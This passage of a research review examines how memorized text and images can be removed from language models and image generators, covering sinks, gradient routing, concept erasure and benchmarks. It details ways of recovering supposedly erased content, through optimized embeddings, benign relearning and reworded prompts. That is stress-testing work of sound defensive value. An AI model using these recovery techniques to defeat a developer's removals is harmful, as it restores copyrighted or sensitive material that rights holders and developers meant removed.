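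The identification numbers are a more practical weakness. Repeated copies need the same number to activate the same sinks. The method tolerated wrong numbers for up to 10 percent of repetitions, but worked much worse at 50 percent. In the larger experiments, a program computed the number from all the tokens in a document, so changing one comma would give a copy a different number. A paragraph of Dickens quoted in 1,000 different essays would activate a different combination of sinks each time, and the shared neurons might then learn it as they learn any common pattern. Given how many near-copies Shilov and colleagues found, a real training set could easily exceed the 10 percent limit unless the developer groups similar passages first.

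### Removing a whole subject

More recent work on gradient routing has avoided some of the earlier problems, but it removes topics instead of passages. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for a subject they wanted to remove. Texts labelled as belonging to that subject changed only the reserved weights. For some of the other texts, they switched the reserved weights off during training, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without them. Texts without a definite label could change all the weights. Training the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights probably explains why deletion did less damage than in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment.

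In a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, the method removed Spanish even when many Spanish texts had no label. When a fifth of them were unlabelled, the general weights learned only as much from 144 million Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from about 1 million. Once the reserved weights specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights rather than the general ones. The researchers also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, which required about 5 percent more computing. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much further training as restoring it after RMU, the post-training method that randomizes activations.

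The developer's labels determine what the reserved weights learn. If a developer labelled all of Dickens's novels, those weights would learn his style as well as his text, and deleting them would remove both. If the developer labelled only the repeated passages, the general weights would not learn style from those passages but could still learn it from the rest of his work. Memorization sinks are better suited to keeping style because all texts train the shared neurons.

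### Memory Dial

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, changed the training loss instead of the network. Their aim was to increase memorization so that they could study its effects. They trained models with

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharpened}}.$$

To compute the sharpened loss, the program divides the model's token scores by 0.1, making the differences between them ten times larger, and then converts them into probabilities. If there are only two candidate tokens and the correct one scores one point lower, the ordinary loss is 1.3 and the sharpened loss is 10. This pushes the model to give each correct token the highest score, as it must to recite a text.

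The researchers added 50 questions and answers from each of five reasoning tests to the training data of six models. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on those questions increased in every case, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed about the same. Memorization can apparently increase without much effect on general ability. This is limited evidence for separability, because reasoning scores are a poor measure of style and adding memories isn't the same as removing them. An $\alpha$ of 0 is ordinary training, so the method can't reduce memorization below its usual level. Zhang and Emami say it isn't meant as a privacy safeguard.

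*TRAP* (2026) found that memorization in fine-tuning increased with smaller datasets, higher learning rates and training past the point where predictions on new data stop improving. The paper defines memorization as fitting "what records do not share". A style that recurs throughout an author's books wouldn't count as memorized under this definition, so reducing memorization should in principle preserve that style.

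### The cost of deciding in advance

Developers have to choose these methods before training starts. Deduplication takes fairly little compute, and it can save at least as much as it uses by shrinking the training set. Sinks require a suitable network, consistent labels for repeated text and neurons that the developer will later discard. Losing these neurons reduces general ability more in smaller models than in larger ones.

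Developers also can't easily tell beforehand which texts need attention. *Position* reports that attempts to forecast which sequences a large model will memorize, using smaller or partly trained models, weren't good enough. Sinks partly avoid this problem because every text gets a number, so a developer doesn't need to list the texts likely to draw complaints. But deleting the whole pool of sinks reduces recitation in general, as the curvature edit does. Deleting only the sinks that belong to one novel would also affect other texts that use the same neurons.

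None of this helps with a model that is already in use, unless the developer trains it again from the start. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) add routing to a finished model, using small modules that suppress selected neurons when a forgotten concept comes up. In tests with adversarial questions, the model's recall score was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best alternative. They conclude that the knowledge is gone. But the original weights don't change, so anyone who can remove the modules will get the knowledge back.

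## Erasing styles and memorized pictures from image generators

Scharrenberg and Sun's results were hard to interpret because their judge couldn't separate an author's style from the content of an excerpt. Image generators allow a cleaner test because a request such as "a dog in Van Gogh style" has separate words for the subject and the style. Researchers can vary one without the other and use classifiers to check both.

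Most of these generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to real pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that guides every step through parts of the network called cross-attention layers. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, but with a memorized prompt the model produces nearly the same training picture every time. Most of the studies below used early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model released in 2022.

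### Removing a style

Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a popular method called ESD, which needs only the name of the style or object to remove. Let $\epsilon(x)$ be the noise the original model predicts in a picture $x$ without a prompt, and $\epsilon(x,c)$ its prediction with the prompt $c$. ESD trains the edited model to predict

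$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x,c)=\epsilon(x)-\eta\,[\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x)].$$

The bracket contains what the prompt adds, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. If one value is 2 without a prompt and 5 with "Van Gogh", the new target at $\eta=1$ is −1, so the name now pushes the picture away from the style.

The researchers tested ESD on four modern artists and a manga series. They asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by a given artist. The artists' real works averaged only 3.85, and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly more than real works by similar artists. After ESD removed the style, the imitations scored 1.12. When ESD removed a different artist's style instead, they scored 2.92, so the damage to other styles was fairly small.

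Gandikota and colleagues hadn't seen the model copy any particular work by these artists. It had apparently learned their styles without memorizing their pictures well enough for anyone to notice.

### UnlearnCanvas

*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from photographs of 20 kinds of object, with 20 photographs of each. The researchers used a commercial photo service to convert every photograph into 60 styles, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. A classifier recognized the styles of the model's pictures 98 percent of the time. When they fine-tuned a model on real paintings instead, the figure was only 56.7 percent. The benchmark is precise because its styles are unusually uniform, but such styles may be easier to remove cleanly than a painter's.

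Each test removes one style or one object. The generator is then asked for pictures with that target, and the removal score is the share in which the classifier no longer recognizes it. The other scores show how often the classifier still recognizes the remaining styles and objects. *I-CARE* (2026) notes that recognition was nearly perfect before the removal, so these scores also measure how much the removal changed.

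The table gives results, in percent, for five of the nine methods. SalUn replaces the target with another concept chosen at random. Concept Ablation replaces it with a generic version, such as an ordinary painting instead of a Van Gogh.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
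| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| EraseDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |

ESD and SalUn removed styles about equally well, both averaging 91 percent over the three scores. But a developer with a memorized novel needs to remove content and keep style, and the object-removal scores are closer to that case. After removing an object, SalUn kept the styles almost perfectly, while ESD lost more than half of them. When prompted for the removed object, the ESD model tended to produce vague pictures resembling waves or trees. The SalUn model still drew recognizable shapes and kept more of the requested style.

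SalUn also compares well with newer methods. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared methods on object removal, and the best averaged 95.3 percent, one percentage point more than SalUn.

Still, removing every dog is very different from removing one picture of a dog. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also ran a narrower test, in which a method had to remove dogs in Van Gogh's style but keep his style for other subjects and dogs in other styles. This is much like removing *Bleak House* while keeping a model's ability to write like Dickens. ESD removed 91 percent of the forbidden combinations, but the classifier then recognized the style in only 5 percent of pictures of other objects. SalUn kept the style in 62 percent of them but removed only 42 percent of the combinations. None of the nine methods both removed more than half of the combinations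 and kept the style in more than half of the other pictures.

The researchers think ESD failed because it learns from a single prompt, which doesn't specify where the removal should stop. A retain set with other subjects in the same style might help. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) reports better removal and retention on UnlearnCanvas than earlier methods, so the 2024 scores may understate what is now possible.

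### Can a few neurons hold a picture?

Memorized pictures, like memorized passages, raise the question of whether the model stores them in a small part of its weights. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) concluded that it often does. They used 500 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training pictures, either exactly or with small variations. For each prompt, they looked for unusually active neurons in the cross-attention layers and switched them off. They then switched the neurons back on one at a time to see which had to stay off to prevent the copying.

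Preventing exact copies required switching off a median of four neurons, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. This lowered the similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 0.80. Even with 750 of the neurons off, the quality of the model's other pictures hardly changed.

But two neurons accounted for 17 percent of the exact copies. One is associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

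Several of the same researchers then tested whether the pictures were still in the model after pruning. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) pruned the model with either NeMo or Wanda, which removes about 1 percent of the weights in certain other layers. Given the original prompts, the NeMo-pruned model still reproduced 20 percent of the exactly memorized pictures, and the Wanda-pruned model reproduced none.

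The researchers changed the prompts' embeddings directly instead of rewording the prompts. They adjusted each embedding over 50 steps to make the model better at reconstructing the memorized picture. The table shows how many pictures came back after pruning and after several kinds of fine-tuning.

| Removal method | Pictures reproduced with an optimized embedding |
|---|---|
| NeMo | 99% |
| Wanda | 72% |
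| ESD | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 97% |
| SISS (unlearns individual pictures) | 39% |
| Fine-tuning all weights against optimized embeddings | 2% |

The embedding itself might have supplied the picture, since the researchers needed the picture to find the embedding. They checked this with pictures the model hadn't memorized. Fifty steps reproduced at most 2 percent of those, and reliable reproduction took more than 500, so the pruned models still contained a great deal of information about the memorized pictures. Ordinary users pose less of a threat, because the method requires a copy of the picture and access to the model's internals.

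Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization isn't local. They started from 100 random embeddings and reached the same picture from every one. The embeddings produced very different activations, and the pruning methods chose different weights to remove for different embeddings. This is strong evidence that the pictures weren't stored only in the pruned weights. It is weaker evidence that they are spread through the whole network, because different embeddings could lead to the same stored copy, and each pruning method searched only one type of layer. Fine-tuning all the weights succeeded and fine-tuning with small add-on matrices failed, which both fit their view.

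Newer studies have found more places where copying can be interrupted. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compared how each cross-attention head behaved with and without the prompt. For memorized pictures, a few heads in the early layers responded unusually strongly to the prompt. Weakening the three most responsive heads in a layer reduced copying substantially, while weakening the three least responsive had almost no effect. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reduced copying by changing only parts of the prompt's embedding, such as the padding after the last word. Since neither method changes the model's weights, both results concern how a prompt leads to a memorized picture and don't establish where the picture is stored.

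That would also explain why NeMo and DoRI seem to disagree. A prompt may trigger a memorized picture through a few neurons even if many other weights help generate it. Language models show a similar pattern, since disabling one attention head can stop recitation and altered prompts can restore text that seemed to be gone.

### Removing one painting and keeping the painter

A few studies have removed a single famous work and looked at the artist's other pictures. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and found minimal effect on the model's general ability to imitate his style. They support this with sample pictures but give no scores from a classifier or human raters. When they erased several artworks at once, the model also became worse at reproducing other memorized art, though its pictures of other things changed little.

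*One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) gives scores for SPM, a method that adds a very small module to the model. The scores measure how closely pictures from the edited model match those from the original, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Work requested | After erasing *The Starry Night* | After erasing *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* |
|---|---|---|
| The erased work | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Two other works by the same artist | 0.87, 0.84 | 0.77, 0.75 |
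| Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Monet's *Water Lilies* | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The edit was precise, but other works by the same artist changed more than works by the other artists, especially for Hokusai, who made *The Great Wave*. This could mean that a work and its artist's style are slightly entangled, or only that the prompts share the artist's name. The score measures only copying, and the paper shows style only in sample pictures.

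A model can also lose an artist's style but still produce a memorized picture. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari and colleagues (2023) removed Van Gogh's style from a model and found that it could still paint *The Starry Night* when asked for it by title. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore recommends erasing both the style and the famous works. When Kumari and colleagues targeted eight memorized pictures directly, the average share of close copies fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent.

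So developers can apparently block a memorized painting and its painter's style independently. But the methods in these experiments may not have actually removed either one. ESD and Concept Ablation, the methods used by Gandikota's and Kumari's teams, did almost nothing to stop optimized embeddings in Kowalczuk and colleagues' test. The method that did stop them trained the model to produce surrogate pictures similar to the originals in content and style but different in detail. Overall picture quality improved slightly, but no study here measured whether a model could still imitate an artist after a removal that withstood optimized embeddings.

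An artist's style may survive the removal of a single picture. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) found that a model imitates an artist better when its training data includes more of that artist's pictures. A model retrained without one of several hundred Van Gogh paintings should therefore imitate him about as well as before.

### Recovering an erased style

Erased styles are often easy to recover too. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) defeated many methods by describing the erased style in other words. When UnlearnCanvas tested removal with prompts optimized to defeat it, every method's removal score fell below 60 percent. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), moderate fine-tuning aimed at a style restored it after ESD or UCE had erased it. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) revived the styles of five painters, including Monet and Picasso, after a pruning method had removed them.

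Styles may be harder to restore than objects. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) fine-tuned models after one version of ESD had erased either golf balls or Van Gogh's style. Golf balls returned after 50 training pictures, and the style took longer. The style didn't return when ESD had changed only the cross-attention layers. The paper attributes the slower return to styles being spread over more of the network, but it compares just one style with one object.

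Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, measured this spread more directly. They erased more than 70 concepts of each kind, then copied the edited model's 16 cross-attention layers into the original model one at a time. If $p_u$ is layer $u$'s share of the total effect, the spread is

$$N=\frac{1}{16\sum_u p_u^2}.$$

This equals 1 if all the layers contribute equally and 1/16 if only one layer contributes. The average was 0.702 for artists' styles (equivalent to about 11 equally important layers), 0.635 for objects (about 10) and 0.229 for celebrities' faces (about 4). Styles are therefore spread across many more layers than faces, but only slightly more than objects. The damage from erasing a style also spread somewhat further into unrelated concepts.

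*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found that, in a newer type of diffusion model, four blocks of layers were enough to capture the styles of about 80 percent of artists, but Van Gogh's needed about 12. Because so many of these experiments use Van Gogh's style, their results may not apply to a typical artist.

### What carries over to text

Style is probably harder to separate from memorized works in a language model than in an image generator. A painter's style affects the colours and brushwork of a whole picture, and a generator can apply it to a dog or a lift without changing what the object is. A writer's style consists largely of word choices, and the same words convey the content. In Dickens's "Fog everywhere. Fog up the river", the repeated noun is part of the style, the subject and the exact wording. Training that makes the passage less likely also makes that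 use of the word less likely, unless other examples of the style counteract it.

Even image generators don't completely separate style from content. *The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) traced which parts of a picture each word in the prompt influenced. Content words often affected mainly the objects, and style words the background and textures, but the degree of separation depended on the prompt and the style.

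Image generators also have a convenient place to block a request, because the prompt influences the picture through the cross-attention layers. The language models in this literature process the prompt and their own output in the same layers, so an edit that stops them from responding to a book's opening words is more likely to affect how they write.

The DoRI test should also work on language models. A researcher could optimize an embedding to make an unlearned model reproduce a page of *Bleak House*, which would be a much harder test than reworded prompts. The control would matter even more than it does for pictures, because a short passage contains far less information and an optimized embedding could more easily encode the words itself. Running the same test on obscure passages of similar length that the model had never seen would show how often that happens. A model retrained without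 the novel would be an even better control.

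## Relearning: whether removed text comes back after more training

Kowalczuk and colleagues recovered pruned pictures by optimizing the prompt's embedding, without changing the model. Researchers who work on language models often test a removal differently, by training the unlearned model on more data and checking whether the removed content returns.

Benign relearning, in which the new training data doesn't contain the unlearned text, gives the clearest evidence. Suppose a developer takes a model that has unlearned *Bleak House* and a model retrained without the book, then trains both on articles about the history of London. If the unlearned model starts reciting the fog paragraph again and the retrained model still can't, unlearning must have suppressed the wording but left it in the weights.

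Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define complete removal as

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning method and $Y$ for the removed answer, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. If it is zero here, nobody could use the unlearned weights to work out which year was correct. Nobody can compute $I$ for a large model, so researchers count how many removed answers come back after more training. If many do, the information was still in the weights, but if few do, it may be gone or the extra training may have failed to recover it.

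How quickly removed text returns is a less reliable guide to whether it was erased. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an invented grammar and then trained on text that lacked some of the rules. The longer this second stage lasted, the longer the network took to relearn the missing rules. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning can therefore be a sign of strong suppression.

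### The first benign relearning experiments

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, introduced benign relearning and tested whether it brings back verbatim text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned the excerpt, and then trained the model on GPT-4-written general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that didn't quote the excerpt. They gave the model the first halves of 15 passages and compared its continuations with the real ones. The continuations overlapped with the real text clearly more than before the extra training, especially when the excerpt had been unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, and some were verbatim.

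The comparison covers the memorizing, unlearned and relearned models, but not a model that never saw the excerpt. This omission matters because gradient ascent often damages a model's English, and any training that repairs it will raise the overlap with the excerpt a little. Repaired English doesn't explain the verbatim continuations as easily.

A simpler experiment suggests how a passage can return. Hu and colleagues made a model memorize lists of names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. They then trained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the original lists had contained the pair seven times, "Mark" came back in every test. With three repetitions it came back in 23 percent of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them intact. A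 memorized passage is a long chain of such links, so retraining a model on the first few words might be enough to bring back the rest.

Deeb and Roger divided each set of facts into five parts, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the unlearned model recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

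Invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, were easier to remove. After two of the three unlearning methods, recovery was below 35 percent. A model that had never learned the birthdays also answered up to 31.2 percent correctly after the same training, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger tested only one such dataset. Still, the result suggests that experiments on fine-tuned text, including TOFU and PSALM, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for a novel in the original training data.

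Deeb and Roger's design would suit tests of verbatim recall. A researcher could make a model unlearn a whole novel, retrain it on half of the chapters and test it on the other half, since little of one chapter's exact wording can be learned from another. The design wouldn't work for style, because the model would learn the style of the remaining chapters from the ones used in retraining. Deeb and Roger make the same point about abilities such as coding.

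### Same authors or same sentence form

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that whether relearning works depends more on the sentence form of the new data than on its subject. Researchers had mostly assumed that relearning works when the new data is about the same subject as the removed data.

The researchers used TOFU's invented authors. They trained Llama 2 7B on all 200 and then had it unlearn ten. They tested whether it could still give those ten authors' full names. Each question began with words such as "What is the full name of the author" and then identified the person, usually by place and date of birth. The researchers compared two datasets for the extra training. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. The other asked for full names in the same form as the test questions, but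 only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

They measured the similarity of two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ by

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length in characters. Turning "Fog up the river" into "Dust up the river" takes four changes, and the longer phrase has 17 characters, so their similarity is 0.76. On average, the same-author questions had a similarity of 0.23 to the test questions, and the same-form questions 0.45.

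The same-form questions restored more names after all three unlearning methods, gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB, which pushes a model away from its original predictions on the forget set, suppressed the names fastest, but the same-form questions then restored all of them. The table compares one set of results with the retrained model's. With only ten authors to forget, each name counts for about ten percentage points.

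| Steps of further training | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same form | Retrained model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The last column makes this study stronger than most because it shows that neither set of questions taught the retrained model any of the missing names. The names that came back must therefore have survived unlearning.

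The same-author questions, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?", failed even though they contained the names. But they trained the model to produce a fact from a name, while the test required it to produce a name from a birthplace and date. Language models often can't reverse a fact they have learned. The same-form questions matched the test in both direction and wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sentence form from the effect of practising the same task.

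### Why the form brings back the names

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to what unlearning had suppressed. They divided each answer into a template ("The full name of the author born in ... is") and a keyword, the name itself, and calculated

$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}.$$

If unlearning suppressed the template and the name equally, the ratio would stay near 1. It rose steadily, which means the model was mainly losing the ability to begin the answer. When the researchers supplied the template, the model filled in the right name about 90 percent of the time. Training on other authors' names restores the template, and the model can then give the right name again.

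This resembles the "Anthony Mark" result and fits the reconstruction hypothesis fairly well. The specific cue was still in the weights, and unlearning had mostly damaged the general patterns the model needed to express it.

Two further experiments did not use invented authors. In the first, researchers made Llama 2 unlearn Harry Potter trivia from its original training, then trained it on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its answers to ten Harry Potter questions improved sharply. Training it instead on passages about Harry and his friends had little effect, even though the passages fully or partly answered five of the questions. However, some scores ended up higher than before unlearning. The trivia had probably also taught the model how to answer questions, which would improve its scores without restoring forgotten facts.

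The second experiment used text closer to ordinary prose. Researchers had a model unlearn a collection of biomedical articles, then took a passage about two enzymes from one of them. They kept its sentence structure but replaced important words with nonsense, as in "Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif". After about 24 steps of training on this text, the model answered five questions about the original passage nearly as well as before unlearning. Training on nonsense in the form of the test questions worked less well. The altered passage, however, still named one of the enzymes and kept long runs of the original wording. Shilov and colleagues found that near-copies like this contribute heavily to memorization, so the experiment shows the effect of shared wording at least as much as shared syntax.

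### The case against topic

The belief that topic matters most came partly from *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark by Hu and colleagues that ranks relearning data by relevance. For Harry Potter trivia, the most relevant text describes Harry himself, the middle level covers wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin used as filler text. In the original results, more relevant text restored more of what had been unlearned.

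Yoon and colleagues found two problems with this comparison. The datasets differed in size, and the benchmark measured recovery after one pass through each, so models trained on the larger sets received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest score, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, the dummy Latin led to about as much recovery as the passages about Harry.

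This is good evidence that topic isn't the main cause, but weaker evidence that syntax is. The three Harry Potter datasets had similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 to the forgotten text, and Yoon and colleagues attribute the nearly equal recovery to these nearly equal scores. But Latin filler text can score as high, so the scores probably reflect little more than chance overlap between letters. If filler text restores answers, a simpler explanation is that almost any ordinary training undoes some of the damage from unlearning.

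Deeb and Roger's results also show that the new data doesn't have to be in the same form as the forgotten text. They used plain sentences to make a model unlearn facts, then retrained it on multiple-choice questions, and most of the facts came back. However, the questions covered facts that the model had unlearned, which may be why the form didn't have to match.

### From sentence templates to an author's style

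Texts with different content can share a style. If unlearning *Bleak House* mainly suppressed Dickens's sentence patterns, the model would lose the style the developer wanted to keep. Training it on *Little Dorrit* might then restore that style and also bring back pages of *Bleak House*. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict for people, brands and other entities that share internal representations, where simply restoring knowledge of one that unlearning has damaged also revives knowledge of another that the developer had to remove.

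Unlearning could instead suppress only what is peculiar to the removed pages. The style would then stay intact, and later training on Dickens would have no damaged patterns to repair. Keeping the style and making the removal last would both depend on this narrow suppression.

All of this is inference, because the evidence comes from sentence templates in questions and answers, which are a poor substitute for literary style. TOFU's name questions repeat the same words in the same order, while Dickens's habits recur in sentences of very different length and wording. Two pages from different Dickens novels would probably score little higher on character similarity than any two pages of English. Yoon and colleagues also compared their two TOFU datasets by parts of speech and grammatical structure, and the ranking was the same. Those measures come closer to style but still leave out rhythm, tone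 and narrative voice.

A direct test would take a model that has unlearned *Bleak House* and train one copy on Dickens's other novels, one on novels by his contemporaries and one on modern non-fiction, all for the same number of steps. Copies of a model retrained without *Bleak House* would get the same training. If shared style brings text back, the unlearned model should recover more of the book's obscure passages after training on Dickens's other novels than after training on the other texts, and the retrained model should recover almost none.

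### Rephrasing the forget set

To prevent this, Yoon and colleagues vary the form of the questions before unlearning. They had GPT-4o reword each question about an author to be forgotten and leave the answer the same. One question became a remark about a person from Kuwait City who grew up to be a writer, followed by "do you know who it was?" With no single template to suppress, unlearning had to make the names themselves less likely. The loss ratio settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, the same-form questions no longer restored any names. Supplying the answer's template didn't restore them either.

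Unlearning with the reworded questions also did less harm to the model's other knowledge, because the model forgot the names in fewer steps. Its average score on the authors it was supposed to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. Both scores are low, but the difference suggests that training against a shared template harms everything else that uses it.

The extra training in this test used the old form of question, so the test doesn't show whether questions in the new forms would bring the names back. The remedy is also harder to apply to a novel, because a memorized passage, unlike a fact, doesn't stay the same when it is reworded. Unlearning a paraphrase of the fog paragraph would target its content rather than its wording. A developer could instead vary the text that comes before the passage, as the researchers varied the questions and kept the answers. Huang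 and colleagues altered their prompts and brought back text that seemed to be gone, which suggests that this might help.

### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by examining the model's activations. They explain that most unlearning methods change the dominant directions in the activations, which capture patterns that many texts share, so retraining on similar data easily reverses the changes. The minor directions hold details specific to particular texts. TOFU's templates and names would fit this division well, although nobody has checked whether they correspond to dominant and minor directions.

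Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. The researchers added it to two existing methods, RMU and MLP Breaking, the second of which pushes the outputs of MLP blocks away from their original values. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients. The table shows accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions after retraining Llama 3.1 8B on the other 80 percent of the forget set. The original model scored 57.6 percent, and guessing would score about 25 percent.

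| Unlearning method | Without MCU | With MCU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| RMU and CIR | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2% | 31.6% |

MCU made little difference here on its own, and CIR accounted for most of the durability in the best result, but the choice of directions seems to matter. With MLP Breaking and CIR, removing the 32 most dominant directions from the loss gave 31.6 percent after retraining, while removing 32 from the middle of the ranking gave 36.9 percent and removing 32 random ones gave 37.6 percent.

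For a novel, the patterns that many pages share would include the author's style, and the minor directions would hold the details of particular pages. A method that avoids the dominant directions might therefore preserve style and last longer. But Xiao and colleagues tested only with multiple-choice questions about facts, which can give different results from tests of written text. Hu and colleagues found that after RMU, further training easily restored multiple-choice answers but couldn't effectively restore sentence completions.

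### Methods that claim durable removal

The strongest claim of durability comes from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to leave its other predictions unchanged. It measures the distance to both targets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. If $q$ is the probability of the next word of the refusal, the strength of the push toward it is

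$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q},$$

compared with $2(1-q)$ for the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When $q$ is 0.001, as it might be at the start, the push is about 0.007 with JensUn and 2.0 with KL. JensUn therefore begins gently, which the researchers credit for its smaller side effects.

They tested it on 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. A fact counted as forgotten only if Llama 3.2 3B answered all of the question's many rewordings incorrectly. Before unlearning, the model answered at least one rewording correctly for 76 percent of the facts. The next table gives this percentage after 400 steps of unlearning and then after further training, either on unrelated general knowledge or on the retain set, which covers related facts. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term, and KL-Div trains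 the model with the KL divergence.

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After retain-set training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL-Div | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

JensUn needed the full 400 steps for this. After 200 steps, the model also seemed to have forgotten everything, but training on the retain set brought back 23 percent of the facts.

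In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the forgotten questions for two of the five subjects and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. This is far less than the recovery Deeb and Roger found with other methods, but it was still rising slightly. Singh and colleagues had no model that had never learned these facts to compare it with, so nobody can say how many of the nine correct answers were lucky guesses. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) compares relearning with a retrained model that gets the same extra training, but for knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as links between entities and take much less compute to retrain than a language model.

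Singh and colleagues trained every unlearning method on five rewordings of each question, but the model still recovered about half of the facts after unlearning with GradDiff. Rephrasing may be enough for invented facts that a model has only just learned, but not for facts from its original training.

Whether a method aims to remove knowledge or suppress it also doesn't predict how long its effect will last. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and its variants as removal, and RMU and refusal training as suppression. In Singh and colleagues' test, RMU and JensUn lasted longer than GradDiff, a variant of gradient ascent. But in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, models trained to refuse recovered the names fastest.

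*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method, DareU, resists relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, though not as well as retraining. The further training used the forget set itself, so some of the recovery was new learning.

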